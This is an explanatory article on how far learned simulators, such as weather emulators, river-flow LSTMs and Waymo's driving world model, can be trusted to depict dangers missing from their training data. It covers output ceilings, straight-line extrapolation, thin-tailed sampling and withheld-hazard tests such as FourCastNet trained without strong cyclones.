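# Trusting learned simulators to depict dangers absent from their training data

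## What learned simulators are and what it means for a danger to be absent

A learned simulator is a neural network that has learned from data, rather than from written equations, to simulate how a system such as the atmosphere, a river or street traffic changes over time. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses one to generate what a car's cameras and laser sensors would register if the car met a tornado. The company says the simulator lets it explore situations its fleet has never observed, so it presumably has no recorded drives it could use to check whether the simulated tornado behaves like a real one.

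Learned simulators do well in everyday conditions. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) review 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and note that GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, beat the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Such scores average over the globe and every day in the test period, and most of those days are harmless. Developers also want to use learned simulators for dangers too rare or too harmful for anyone to have recorded, but a good average score is weak evidence that the simulators can do this.

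Two types of learned simulator come up repeatedly in this field. An emulator imitates weather records or the output of a physics-based model, which is a simulator that solves written equations. A world model makes predictions that depend on an agent's actions, such as a steering command.

### How a learned simulator works

Training starts from recordings cut into moments. Each moment is a state: for weather, the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at every point of a grid; for video, the pixels of a frame. The developers give the network one state, or a few successive ones, and compare its output with the state that in fact came next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the error smaller, and repeats this across the whole record. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*,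 write the result for many weather emulators as

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …)

where x(t) is the state at time t, Δt is the time step, commonly 6 to 12 hours, and f is the trained network, which computes the change over one step.

To predict further ahead, the user feeds the output back in as the next input. This is called a rollout, and forty six-hour steps make a ten-day forecast. From the second step onwards, the network works from its own earlier output, including any errors. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) describe Genie 3, the general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind on which Waymo built its simulator. They note that inaccuracies tend to accumulate in this way, but that Genie 3's scenes still stay largely consistent for several minutes, which at 24 frames a second means thousands of predictions in a row.

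A network that outputs a single next state tends to understate extremes. If training minimises squared error, the best single answer is the average of the possible next states. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city. The average is a broad, weak disturbance across both tracks, which matches neither outcome. Many newer models therefore learn a probability distribution over next states, p(x(t + Δt) | x(t), x(t − Δt), …), and draw samples from it. A set of samples, or ensemble, gives a range of possible futures, some of which may be severe.

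In a world model, the prediction also depends on an action. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, write this as p(o(t + 1) | o(1), …, o(t), a(t)), where o is an observation such as a video frame and a is an action such as braking. Safety tests need the action because a recording cannot react to it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) notes that when logged traffic is replayed, the other cars move but don't react to what the tested car does.

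### How it differs from a physics-based model

For more than half a century, forecasters have used physics-based models that solve the equations of atmospheric motion step by step. The equations do not cover some processes, such as thunderclouds smaller than a grid cell, so scientists approximate these with formulas whose parameters they fit to data. If a formula has the wrong form, it produces a structural error, which no choice of parameters can remove.

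Messori and colleagues acknowledge such weaknesses but still see a difference in kind, because the range of historical data does not limit a physics-based model, whereas a model that has learned only from the past must extrapolate. The equations of motion hold for a hurricane as well as a breeze, but a network's learned map is not guaranteed to hold outside its fitting conditions, the range of circumstances that its training or tuning data cover. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Safe World Models* that a physics simulator may carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned one carries assumptions about its data and how well it generalises.

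In weather forecasting the two approaches overlap, because most emulators learn from a record made partly with a physics-based model. ECMWF produces this record, called ERA5, by combining historical observations with a weather model. ERA5 reconstructs the world's weather hourly from January 1940 to the present on a 31-kilometre grid. It covers the whole globe, including places with no instruments, so its values are estimates and can be wrong.

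A danger can be missing at full strength from the training data even when it has happened and instruments measured it. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that when the windstorm Egon neared Dieppe in January 2017, gusts in ERA5 peaked at 32.7 metres per second, while the observed maximum was 40.6, so an emulator trained on ERA5 learns a weaker storm than the one that occurred.

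### Kinds of absence

A danger is absent only relative to a particular body of data. The kinds of absence below run roughly from easiest to hardest for a learned simulator, based on how much the model must fill in beyond the data. This order is based on reasoning, not measurement.

In the mildest case, a danger is missing from one organisation's logs but present in the broader data used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Waymo's tornado is probably an example. The company contrasts its approach with simulators that learn only from a firm's own driving, and attributes its rare scenes to Genie 3's pretraining on a very large and varied collection of videos. If that collection includes tornado footage, the model has real examples to draw on. But ordinary video contains no lidar readings (distances measured by laser), so the model has to produce the lidar image of the funnel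 using links between pictures and lidar that it learned in other scenes.

A danger can also be new to one place but familiar elsewhere, like the record rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Translocation means predicting such an event from similar events in other places. It is harder than reproducing familiar footage because the model must have learned the process separately from its location. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with NVIDIA's weather emulator, FourCastNet, by removing one ocean basin's strong tropical cyclones from the training data. The model could still forecast strong storms, though less well than a version trained on all the data.

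Recombination means producing a new scene from elements that each occur in the training data but never together. One of Waymo's simulated scenes is a street of palm trees in a tropical city, covered in snow. Unlike translocation, which has at least one complete example of the event in the data, recombination has none, so the model must supply the interactions between the parts. These matter little for palms and snow, because the scene mostly has to look right. They would matter more in another Waymo scene, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, if a car had to drive through it, because the car would push the water and the water would push the furniture.

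Magnitude extrapolation means producing an event stronger than any in the training data. Unlike a recombination, which can keep every quantity within its familiar range, it requires output outside that range. Meteorologists call an event a grey swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. Researchers can create one artificially with a withheld-hazard test, in which they remove a class of dangerous events from the training data and then test the model on them. When Sun and colleagues removed every Category 3 to 5 cyclone worldwide from FourCastNet's training data, the model forecast that Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, would weaken. The remaining data contained equally extreme pressures and winds in storms outside the tropics, where pressure and wind are related differently, but these examples did not help. Whether an event falls outside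 the training range therefore depends on the relations between quantities as well as their individual values.

However, a learned simulator can produce events more extreme than any in its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall generator that produced such storms after being trained without the 96 most extreme storm windows in its record, including Hurricane Harvey. *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the general claim that AI forecasts fail past historical extremes.

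The hardest case is an absent mechanism, meaning a cause that never operated in the data or never varied on its own. A record cyclone is a more intense version of a familiar process, but a model has no example from which to learn the effect of an absent mechanism. Beucler and colleagues discuss this problem for future greenhouse gas levels and conclude that learning the climate's response from observations alone appears infeasible.

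Carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the record, so a network can use it to identify the date and memorise when each major El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific) took place. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) therefore barred it as an input in *AIMIP Phase 1*, a comparison of eight AI climate models. They also asked for simulations with seas 2 and 4 degrees warmer, using models whose learned parts were trained only on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014. The predictions diverged, and there are no observations to show which is closest.

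A single hazard can be absent in several of these ways at once. Outsiders often cannot tell which ways apply because they don't know what the training data contain. Waymo describes the pretraining videos only as diverse and extremely large in number.

### What a simulation has to get right

Some tests need little more than a picture that looks right, such as a test of whether a car's cameras can pick out a funnel cloud against a dark sky.

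If the engineer wants to know whether the car gets away, the simulator must also get right what happens after the start, including where the debris goes and what the other drivers do when the car brakes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that realistic images may conceal errors in causality and physics. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that when an apple falls in a scene generated from a text prompt, it can be unclear whether it falls because of the scene's physics or simply because of the prompt. Likewise, if a tornado appears because an engineer typed the word, only what happens after it appears can count as a prediction.

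An insurer or a flood planner also wants the probability to be correct. The usual standard is probability calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when a model gives a 10 per cent chance of a gale, a gale should follow about one time in ten. A danger that has never occurred has no observed frequency to compare with the model's probability. Beucler and colleagues add that common training methods can get the probabilities right for each variable separately but wrong for combinations of variables. Suppose extreme rain and an extreme tide each have a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of both together is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent but can be as high as 1 in 100 if they are not, and that difference may determine how high a coastal town should build its sea wall.

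A simulator can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Picking a random January day from the past forty years gives a realistic day and, over many draws, about the right frequency of frost, but it is useless as a forecast for tomorrow.

### Scenario use and frequency use

Scenario use treats a simulated danger as something that could happen, without estimating how often. Waymo's stated aim of testing some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them is an example. The event has to be possible and has to unfold realistically, at least in the respects that affect the test. If a car fails in a simulated tornado, engineers have something to investigate, even if the fault turns out to be in the simulator. A pass is weaker evidence, because the simulated tornado may be gentler than a real one.

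Frequency use means using simulations to estimate how probable a danger is. A planner who wants to know the river level that has a 1 per cent chance of being reached each year needs the simulations to include severe storms in the right proportion. A simulator can get that proportion wrong even if each storm it produces is realistic.

People can easily slip from scenario use into frequency use, for example by treating the number of crashes in a thousand generated scenes as an estimate of the crash rate. If engineers requested the hazards, that number depends on their requests. Similarly, the rainfall generator in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* produced storms beyond the boundary after its developers set it to an extreme-storm regime. This result shows that the generator can produce such storms, but not how often to expect them.

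### Judging a model by its purpose

People often ask whether a model is "valid" without saying for what purpose. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can establish the truth of a model of a natural system. Such systems are open, meaning that their inputs are never fully known and the measurements depend on assumptions. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out. A faulty model may therefore match the data, so it is a fallacy to infer from a match that the model is true.

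Oreskes and colleagues argue that a match with the data supports a model to some degree but does not guarantee its future performance. Errors too small to notice over the historical record can grow over longer periods, and the system itself can change. They cite a review of five studies that checked earlier predictions, in which none of the models had predicted the future accurately. They were writing about physics-based models, such as those of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but they remark that the same is no doubt true of many artificial intelligence models. Different models can fit the same data, and this problem is probably worse for neural networks, which have far more adjustable parameters. Oreskes and colleagues see models as mainly useful for guiding further study and exploring "what if" questions, which is close to scenario use.

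Instead of asking whether a model is valid, one can ask whether it is adequate for a purpose. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2024) lists fitness for purpose as one meaning of model quality. On this view, a model is adequate if particular users, working in a particular way and in particular circumstances, are very likely to achieve their goal with it. Past success matters only as far as it bears on that goal. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) discusses climate scientists who gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. Similarly, a driving simulator could be adequate for checking whether cameras detect a tornado but inadequate for estimating how many cars would survive one.

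Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that this standard can work badly for data when different people produce and use them. Wallis's example comes from microbiome research, but ERA5 is in a similar position, since its producers started it before training neural networks became one of its main uses. Users may not know the data's weaknesses, and the people who do know them may not know what the data will be used for. This makes adequacy harder to judge, but it is no reason to go back to calling models valid in general.

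The most direct way to judge a model's adequacy is to test it on a sample of the cases people intend to use it for and count the successes. No such sample exists for a danger that nobody has recorded, so the evidence has to come from other cases, along with an argument that those cases are similar enough in the respects that matter.

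## What a neural network does beyond the range of its data

The network's design can provide part of that argument. A neural network outputs a number for any input, even a storm twice as big as any in its training data, and its mathematics limits what that number can be. Some networks have a maximum output. Others continue in a straight line where the real hazard curves upwards. Networks that draw random samples may draw extreme ones far too rarely.

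### A ceiling on river floods

Hydrologists often predict river flow with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which takes in daily rainfall, temperature and facts about the catchment, the land that drains into the river. An LSTM has a set of memory cells, which let rain from weeks ago affect today's flow. For each cell it computes

c(t) = f(t) · c(t − 1) + i(t) · g(t)

h(t) = o(t) · tanh(c(t))

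where c is the cell's content on day t, g is the new information from that day's inputs, and h is the cell's output. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates every day. The forget gate f sets how much old content stays, the input gate i sets how much new information gets in, and the output gate o sets how much the cell passes on. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The predicted flow is then

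flow = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where the weights w and the constant b no longer change once training is over.

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) show in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin* that the predicted flow can never exceed b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|, because every cell output h lies between −1 and 1. Suppose an LSTM has three cells with weights 20, −15 and 10, and b is 5. The units are millimetres per day, because hydrologists divide flow by catchment area to compare rivers of different sizes. The maximum flow is then 5 + 20 + 15 + 10 = 50. To approach it, the second cell's output must approach −1 while the other two approach +1. If heavy rain only brings the second output down to 0, the predicted flow stays below 35, however hard it rains.

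Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, looked for both kinds of limit in real LSTMs. They trained five networks of 64 cells each on ten years of daily data from 196 Swiss catchments. The networks' average ceiling was 73 millimetres per day, although the training data included 66 days above that level, the largest at 183 millimetres. The networks could not reproduce these floods even though they had processed them 20 times during training. Baste and colleagues could not establish why, but they suggest that such days were too rare to have much influence and that networks trained on squared error tend to underestimate extremes.

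This did not show up in hydrologists' usual test score, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the river's mean flow. The LSTMs had a median score of 0.84 on later years, while a hybrid model scored 0.79. The hybrid uses an LSTM to set the parameters of HBV, a simple physics-based model that passes water through a series of stores.

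Baste and colleagues then tested both models on synthetic storms. They picked 201 days of heavy rain in 25 of the catchments and replaced the recorded rainfall with the amounts that the Swiss weather service expects once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest flow the LSTMs predicted, after 304 millimetres of rain in one day, was 60 millimetres per day, well below their own ceiling. Raising the rain to an unrealistic 1,000 millimetres a day for several days did not increase it. In the three events with the most runoff, rainfall rose by 39 per cent from the 50-year to the 300-year storm, while peak flow rose by 6 per cent in the LSTMs and 51 per cent in the hybrid. Hydrologists usually expect a larger share of the rain to run off in bigger storms, because more of the ground is already saturated.

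In the one-day storms, the gates often kept new rain out of the memory cells or discarded earlier information. Many cells were not full, meaning their tanh was not yet close to 1, and their number barely changed as the rain increased, so full cells do not seem to explain the network's response. As a made-up example of how a gate can keep rain out, suppose training has given one cell the input gate i = σ(2 − 0.02 × rain), where σ is the S-shaped function that keeps gates between 0 and 1. The gate is at 0.73 with 50 millimetres of rain but at 0.02 with 300 millimetres, so the cell takes in almost nothing from the larger storm. A gate like this may work well for all the rain in the training data.

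Larger networks and more varied data raise the limits, but not by enough:

| LSTM | Ceiling | Highest flow in the storm tests | Largest flood in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 cells, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 cells, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

(All values are in millimetres per day, from Baste and colleagues.)

Training on varied catchments raises the ceiling because the network needs larger weights to fit the floods of wetter catchments. Kratzert and colleagues compared one LSTM trained on 531 American catchments with 531 LSTMs trained on one catchment each. Over a ten-year test period, only 10 daily flows exceeded the joint model's ceiling, while more than 6,000 exceeded the ceilings of the separate models. Adding cells is a less certain remedy. In *The relationship between theoretical maximum prediction limits of the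 LSTM and network size*, Klotz, Baste and colleagues (2025) point out that the ceiling would grow with the number of cells if the weights were random, but that training complicates the relationship.

Baste and colleagues also tried penalising the largest errors more heavily. This raised the ceiling to about 101, but the flows in the storm tests did not rise to match, and the median score on ordinary days fell to 0.75. A variant with gates that can exceed 1 had a lower ceiling than the original.

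In the storm tests, Baste and colleagues changed only the rainfall, so the other weather inputs may not have fitted such a storm. They also applied rainfall estimates for single points to whole catchments. Nobody has observed how these rivers respond to such rain, so the hybrid's larger floods are more plausible but not necessarily correct. The hybrid's flow rises almost in proportion to the rain because HBV is built on the assumption that its stores release water in proportion to their contents. Still, an LSTM that cannot output a flood already in its records is inadequate for designing a dam.

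### Floods left out of training

LSTMs did better in an earlier test that withheld large floods from training. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM on 498 American catchments, using only years in which the river stayed at or below its 5-year flood, a level it exceeds in about one year in five, and tested it on years with bigger floods. The LSTM was more accurate than the Sacramento model, a physics-based model fitted to the same training years, and its accuracy seemed to fall more slowly as floods grew.

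That second finding did not hold once the data were divided correctly. *Corrigendum to "Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events"* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) reported that the original code had started each year on the wrong date. In the corrected results, the two models get worse at a similar rate, though the LSTM remains more accurate at every flood size. The US National Water Model, which is also physics-based, did better than both on floods rarer than 1 in 25 years, but its developers had not excluded extreme floods when they fitted it.

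These results are compatible with a ceiling. A 5-year flood is extreme only for its own river, and a record flood in a dry catchment can be smaller than an ordinary one in a wet catchment. An LSTM trained on hundreds of rivers may therefore need only translocation for many of the withheld floods, and magnitude extrapolation for relatively few. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation to extreme events* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for this from a similar test on 531 catchments. The LSTM in that test had a ceiling of 83.9 millimetres per day and never predicted more than 78.9. It did badly in a group of very wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest. In seven of the ten with the largest errors, the rarest floods were above the ceiling, so the model could not have predicted them from any rainfall input.

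Across the whole country, however, the LSTM, a hybrid and HBV alone all had errors close to 60 per cent on the rarest floods. The models with physics in them had no ceiling but still underestimated these floods, apparently for other reasons. One is a structural error in HBV, which has no fast route for rain to run straight off the surface. Another is that in some of the largest floods, the recorded rainfall was less than the water that came down the river, because gauges had missed rain or snow was melting.

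Poor rainfall records may also help explain why, in the 2022 study, an LSTM that conserves mass predicted the withheld floods less accurately than an ordinary LSTM. Conserving mass means that the model has to account for all the rain it receives. Frame and colleagues had expected this constraint to help in record storms, where an ordinary LSTM can lose water. They argue that a constraint can only narrow the set of functions a network can learn, so it helps only if it makes a good one easier to find. If the recorded rain is too low, a model that conserves mass cannot produce enough flow, whereas an ordinary LSTM can learn to compensate.

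Adding the right physical process to a model may help more than imposing a general conservation law. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid built from HBV, with an added fast route for surface runoff that HBV lacked. On floods rarer than 1 in 100 years, the hybrid's error in peak flow was 34 per cent lower than an LSTM's, though their overall scores were about equal. The two models used different weather data, which makes the comparison less reliable. A cleaner test compared the hybrid with a version without the fast route, which had nearly the same overall score but larger errors on flood peaks of every rarity.

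Physical equations do not guarantee physical behaviour either. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 32 hydrological models conserve mass, energy and momentum. In one test, runoff has to fall when the air warms and rainfall stays the same. Physics-based models passed 76 per cent of the tests that applied to them, and AI models passed 74 per cent. An LSTM built for flood forecasting failed 6 of its 11 applicable tests. A good fit does not rule out such failures. One simple model in the paper had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.93 despite a hidden loss of 15 per cent of its water.

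### Straight lines beyond the data

Many weather emulators predict the change over one time step and add it to the current state, so a fixed ceiling matters less for them. An emulator that can deepen a storm by at most 5 hectopascals (a unit of air pressure) in a six-hour step could still deepen it by 50 over ten steps. It matters more whether each step remains realistic once the storm is outside the training range.

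Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), which is flat when z is negative and rises in a straight line when z is positive. A network of ReLUs fits a curve with many short straight pieces. Because the network has a finite number of units, it has a finite number of bends, and far enough in any one direction, past the last bend, its output is exactly linear.

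Braking distance shows why this can be dangerous. A car that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. Suppose the training data cover speeds from 0 to 20. A network with four ReLUs can fit them closely:

distance = 0.5 · max(0, v) + max(0, v − 5) + max(0, v − 10) + max(0, v − 15)

Between 0 and 20 metres per second, the network's predicted distance is never wrong by more than about 60 centimetres. But its last bend is at 15, and beyond that it adds 3.5 metres for every extra metre per second. At 30 metres per second, it predicts 75 metres when the true distance is 90. At 40, which is 144 kilometres per hour, it predicts 110 metres instead of 160, so a simulated car would stop safely where a real one would crash. Tests inside the training range would not reveal this problem. A straight-line extension like this will eventually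 underestimate a hazard that grows faster and faster, and overestimate one that levels off.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the function learned by a very wide two-layer network approaches a straight line along any straight path away from the origin. The remaining difference in slope shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof assumes that the network is trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, and that the weights change very little during training. In their experiments, the functions that networks learned from curves such as quadratics became nearly linear a short distance outside the training range. These networks can extrapolate correctly if the true relationship is linear and the training data cover enough directions.

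One remedy is to build the curve into the inputs. If engineers supply v² as well as the speed v, braking distance becomes a linear function of the inputs, and the network has a chance of extrapolating correctly. But they have to already know the right formula, and for an unfamiliar danger they may not.

Some statistical methods rely on weaker, explicit assumptions. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2024) proposes one that assumes noise is added to the input before the curve is applied, so that Y = g(X + η), where X is the measured input, η is the noise and g is a curve that always rises or always falls. Suppose speedometers can be wrong by up to 2 metres per second. Cars with a reading of 20 are then travelling at anything from 18 to 22, and their braking distances range from about 32 to 48 metres. The longest of these distances show how the curve behaves at 22, although no reading was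 above 20. Ordinary regression loses this information because it estimates only the average distance for each reading, whereas engression learns the whole distribution. But engression can extrapolate only about as far as the noise reaches, and it gains nothing if the noise comes from measuring the distance instead of the speed.

In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) use the statistical theory of extremes to transform the input and the outcome to a common scale. They then assume that the relationship near the edge of the data has a simple form that continues beyond it. Braking distance roughly illustrates why changing the scale can help. On logarithmic scales, its quadratic relationship with speed becomes a straight line with a slope of 2, which is easy to extend. Under their assumptions, they can put limits on the error outside the training range.

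A ReLU network also has a built-in assumption about what lies beyond the data, but its designers rarely choose that assumption with the particular hazard in mind. An expert can at least examine the assumption behind engression or progression and reject it. Neither method can predict a change of mechanism, such as tyres starting to float on a wet road above a certain speed, if the data contain no sign of it.

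### Samplers with thin tails

Generators that draw samples have a further problem, which concerns how often extremes appear. A diffusion model, for example, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a weather map or a video. The noise usually follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, in which very large values almost never occur. The network can stretch these values, but there may be a limit to how much. Mathematicians call a map G L-Lipschitz if

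|G(z) − G(z′)| ≤ L · |z − z′|

for every pair of inputs z and z′, so that a change in the input never causes a change more than L times as large in the output. Let z be standard Gaussian noise with any number of components, and let G(z) be a single number, such as a storm's peak rainfall. A standard result then says that

P(G(z) > median + kL) ≤ P(N > k)

where N is a single standard Gaussian variable. For k = 5, the right-hand side is about 3 in 10 million.

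Many hazards have heavier tails than this, so very large events are less rare. For example, a Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x of at least 1 has a median of about 1.26. It exceeds that median by more than 5 with probability 6.26⁻³, or about 4 in 1,000. A generator with L = 1 would produce such events more than 10,000 times too rarely. With a larger L, the shortfall begins at more extreme events but still occurs, because the Gaussian tail eventually falls faster than any power of x. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2020) proves this for one family of generators.

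In practice, the bound is often too weak to be useful, because L can be huge. If each of ten layers can double a difference, L may be as high as 1,024. The bound then guarantees only that the output exceeds its median by 5 no more than about half the time, which is almost no restriction. A network with a large L can imitate a heavy tail very well over the range of its data.

The error then appears further out. The function P(N > z)^(−1/3) turns Gaussian noise into exactly the Pareto distribution above. Its slope is about 0.3 at the median, 45 at z = 4 and 260 at z = 5. If a generator has learned this function perfectly up to z = 4 and continues in a straight line, as a ReLU network might, it will be correct for all events down to a probability of about 1 in 30,000. For the event with a probability of 1 in 3.5 million, it will give a size of about 76, half the true value of 152, and a few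 thousand observations would not reveal the error.

A generator with thin tails can still generate extremes on request. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* produced 32 continuations from the first six hours of each withheld storm, with the rainfall generator's controls set for extreme storms. Those settings shift the whole distribution towards severe outcomes, so an extreme storm does not require a one-in-a-million draw of noise. Thin tails are therefore mainly a problem for estimating how often extremes occur, and less of one for creating scenarios.

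One solution is to start from noise that already has heavy tails. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (Pandey, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Gaussian with Student's t-distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of x. The parameter ν controls how heavy the tail is. With ν = 3, the noise exceeds 5 about 8 times in 1,000, compared with 3 times in 10 million for the Gaussian, so the network can produce a heavy tail without extreme stretching. On high-resolution weather data, the paper's models reproduced the tails better than standard diffusion models did.

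The developers still have to choose ν or tune it to the data, and the choice has its largest effect where data are scarcest. The noise exceeds 2 about 7 per cent of the time with ν = 3 and about 5 per cent with ν = 5, but values above 20 are about 45 times as likely with ν = 3. A record too short to contain such extreme values provides little evidence about which setting is right.

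## Experiments that remove the dangerous events before training

A network's design can rule out some outputs but rarely determines how it will handle a particular danger. Researchers can find out with a withheld-hazard test, in which they remove that danger from the training data and then check how the trained network simulates it.

### How a withheld-hazard test works

Researchers first choose a measurable boundary for the hazard, such as an air pressure below which a cyclone counts as severe. They delete every training example beyond the boundary and train a network from random starting weights, because an existing network's weights may retain what it learned from the deleted events. They also train an identical network on the full record as a control. They then run both networks on real events beyond the boundary and compare the forecasts with what happened.

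Developers more often use a random split, which sets aside a random part of the record for testing. If the record contains 100 severe storms and the developers set aside a fifth of it, the model trains on about 80 of the storms and is tested on the rest. A withheld-hazard test instead removes all 100 from the training data, so it measures how well the model predicts severe storms without having trained on any.

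Because the withheld events happened, researchers can compare the forecasts with what was observed. They also know that the training data contain no examples. If a control network trained with examples predicts the events well and the network trained without them does not, the missing examples are the likely cause. Without a control, the failure might only mean that the events were hard to predict. Messori and colleagues review tests on records that happen to fall after a model's training period, but these tests usually lack a control.

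Messori and colleagues also describe an early removal test that Scher and Messori published in 2019. It used the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution moves chaotically around a butterfly-shaped set of states. A network trained on the whole set reproduced it almost perfectly, but networks trained with part of the set removed did very badly on that part.

### Cyclones without examples

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues applied the method to FourCastNet, using ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, which falls as the storm strengthens. To remove Category 3 to 5 cyclones, they deleted the global data for every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals.

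This removed a quarter of the training data, including ordinary weather elsewhere on the planet at those moments. A network might do worse simply because it had less to learn from, so Sun and colleagues trained a second control on an equally small dataset that had the same mix of seasons but kept all the strong cyclones. They also trained two further versions, each with strong cyclones removed from only one ocean basin.

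| Version | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About as good as the full version |
| No strong cyclones | Strong cyclones everywhere | Stopped strengthening near 980 hectopascals |
| No western Pacific | Strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Strengthened in that basin, often to well below 970 |
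| No North Atlantic | Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Strengthened in that basin, often to well below 970 |

(Results from Sun and colleagues.)

Sun and colleagues trained each version five times from different random weights, which made 25 networks. The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours. They call these storms Category 5. More than 20 Category 5 storms actually occurred in those years, but ERA5 makes many of them too weak to meet the threshold. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states per storm, giving 5,100 forecasts for each version.

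When the forecasts began a day before a storm crossed the 988 boundary, the version trained without strong cyclones had some success for about a day. Then its storm almost stopped strengthening, while the real one continued. When the forecasts began a day after the crossing, the network started from a storm outside the range of pressures in its training data and weakened it back towards that range. A few forecasts did reach 970, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

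For Hurricane Lee, all 255 forecasts from this version stayed above 980 hPa, while the pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa. Forecasts of the storm were all far too weak, even though forecasters often treat agreement within an ensemble as a sign of confidence. The full and random versions predicted Lee's rapid strengthening about a day late, but almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5 pressures.

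A developer who checked only the usual scores would have had no reason to suspect that the model trained without strong cyclones could not forecast a severe one. It was about as accurate as the controls for global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. It even predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well, since a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

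The two versions trained without one basin's strong cyclones did much better. Each predicted strengthening for every test storm in that basin. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the full version. This is evidence of translocation, and it surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs implicitly contain information about location, which a network could have used to learn separate rules for each ocean. The remaining gap with the full version may be due to fewer strong cyclones in the training data.

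Sun and colleagues also checked whether the storms obeyed a basic physical relationship. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g · dZ/dr = V²/r + f · V

where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation at that latitude. For a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, at 20 degrees north, the pressure surface has to rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre away from the centre. Storms in ERA5 satisfy the equation. The forecast storms broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the full version was no better than the one without strong cyclones. Breaking this balance therefore does not explain why only one of them failed, and enforcing it might not help.

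The experiment tested a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5, but this network would probably have struggled with even a moderately stronger storm, because its forecasts stalled only about 8 hectopascals past the limit of its training data. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect similar emulators to share the weakness but did not test them.

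Newer emulators are better at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three probabilistic emulators on 178 cyclones. One, FGN, gave better track forecasts than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. However, the emulators had strong cyclones in their training data, so the comparison does not show how they would perform if those cyclones had been removed.

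### Record rain in Dubai

A surprisingly good forecast of heavy rain in Dubai led to the cyclone experiment. On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100-kilometre square around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The highest value for that square in the emulators' training data was 33 millimetres.

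Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* that GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 eight days ahead. ECMWF's emulator AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well. FuXi, another emulator, got the timing and location right but predicted only about 25 millimetres five days ahead, rising to 44 one day ahead.

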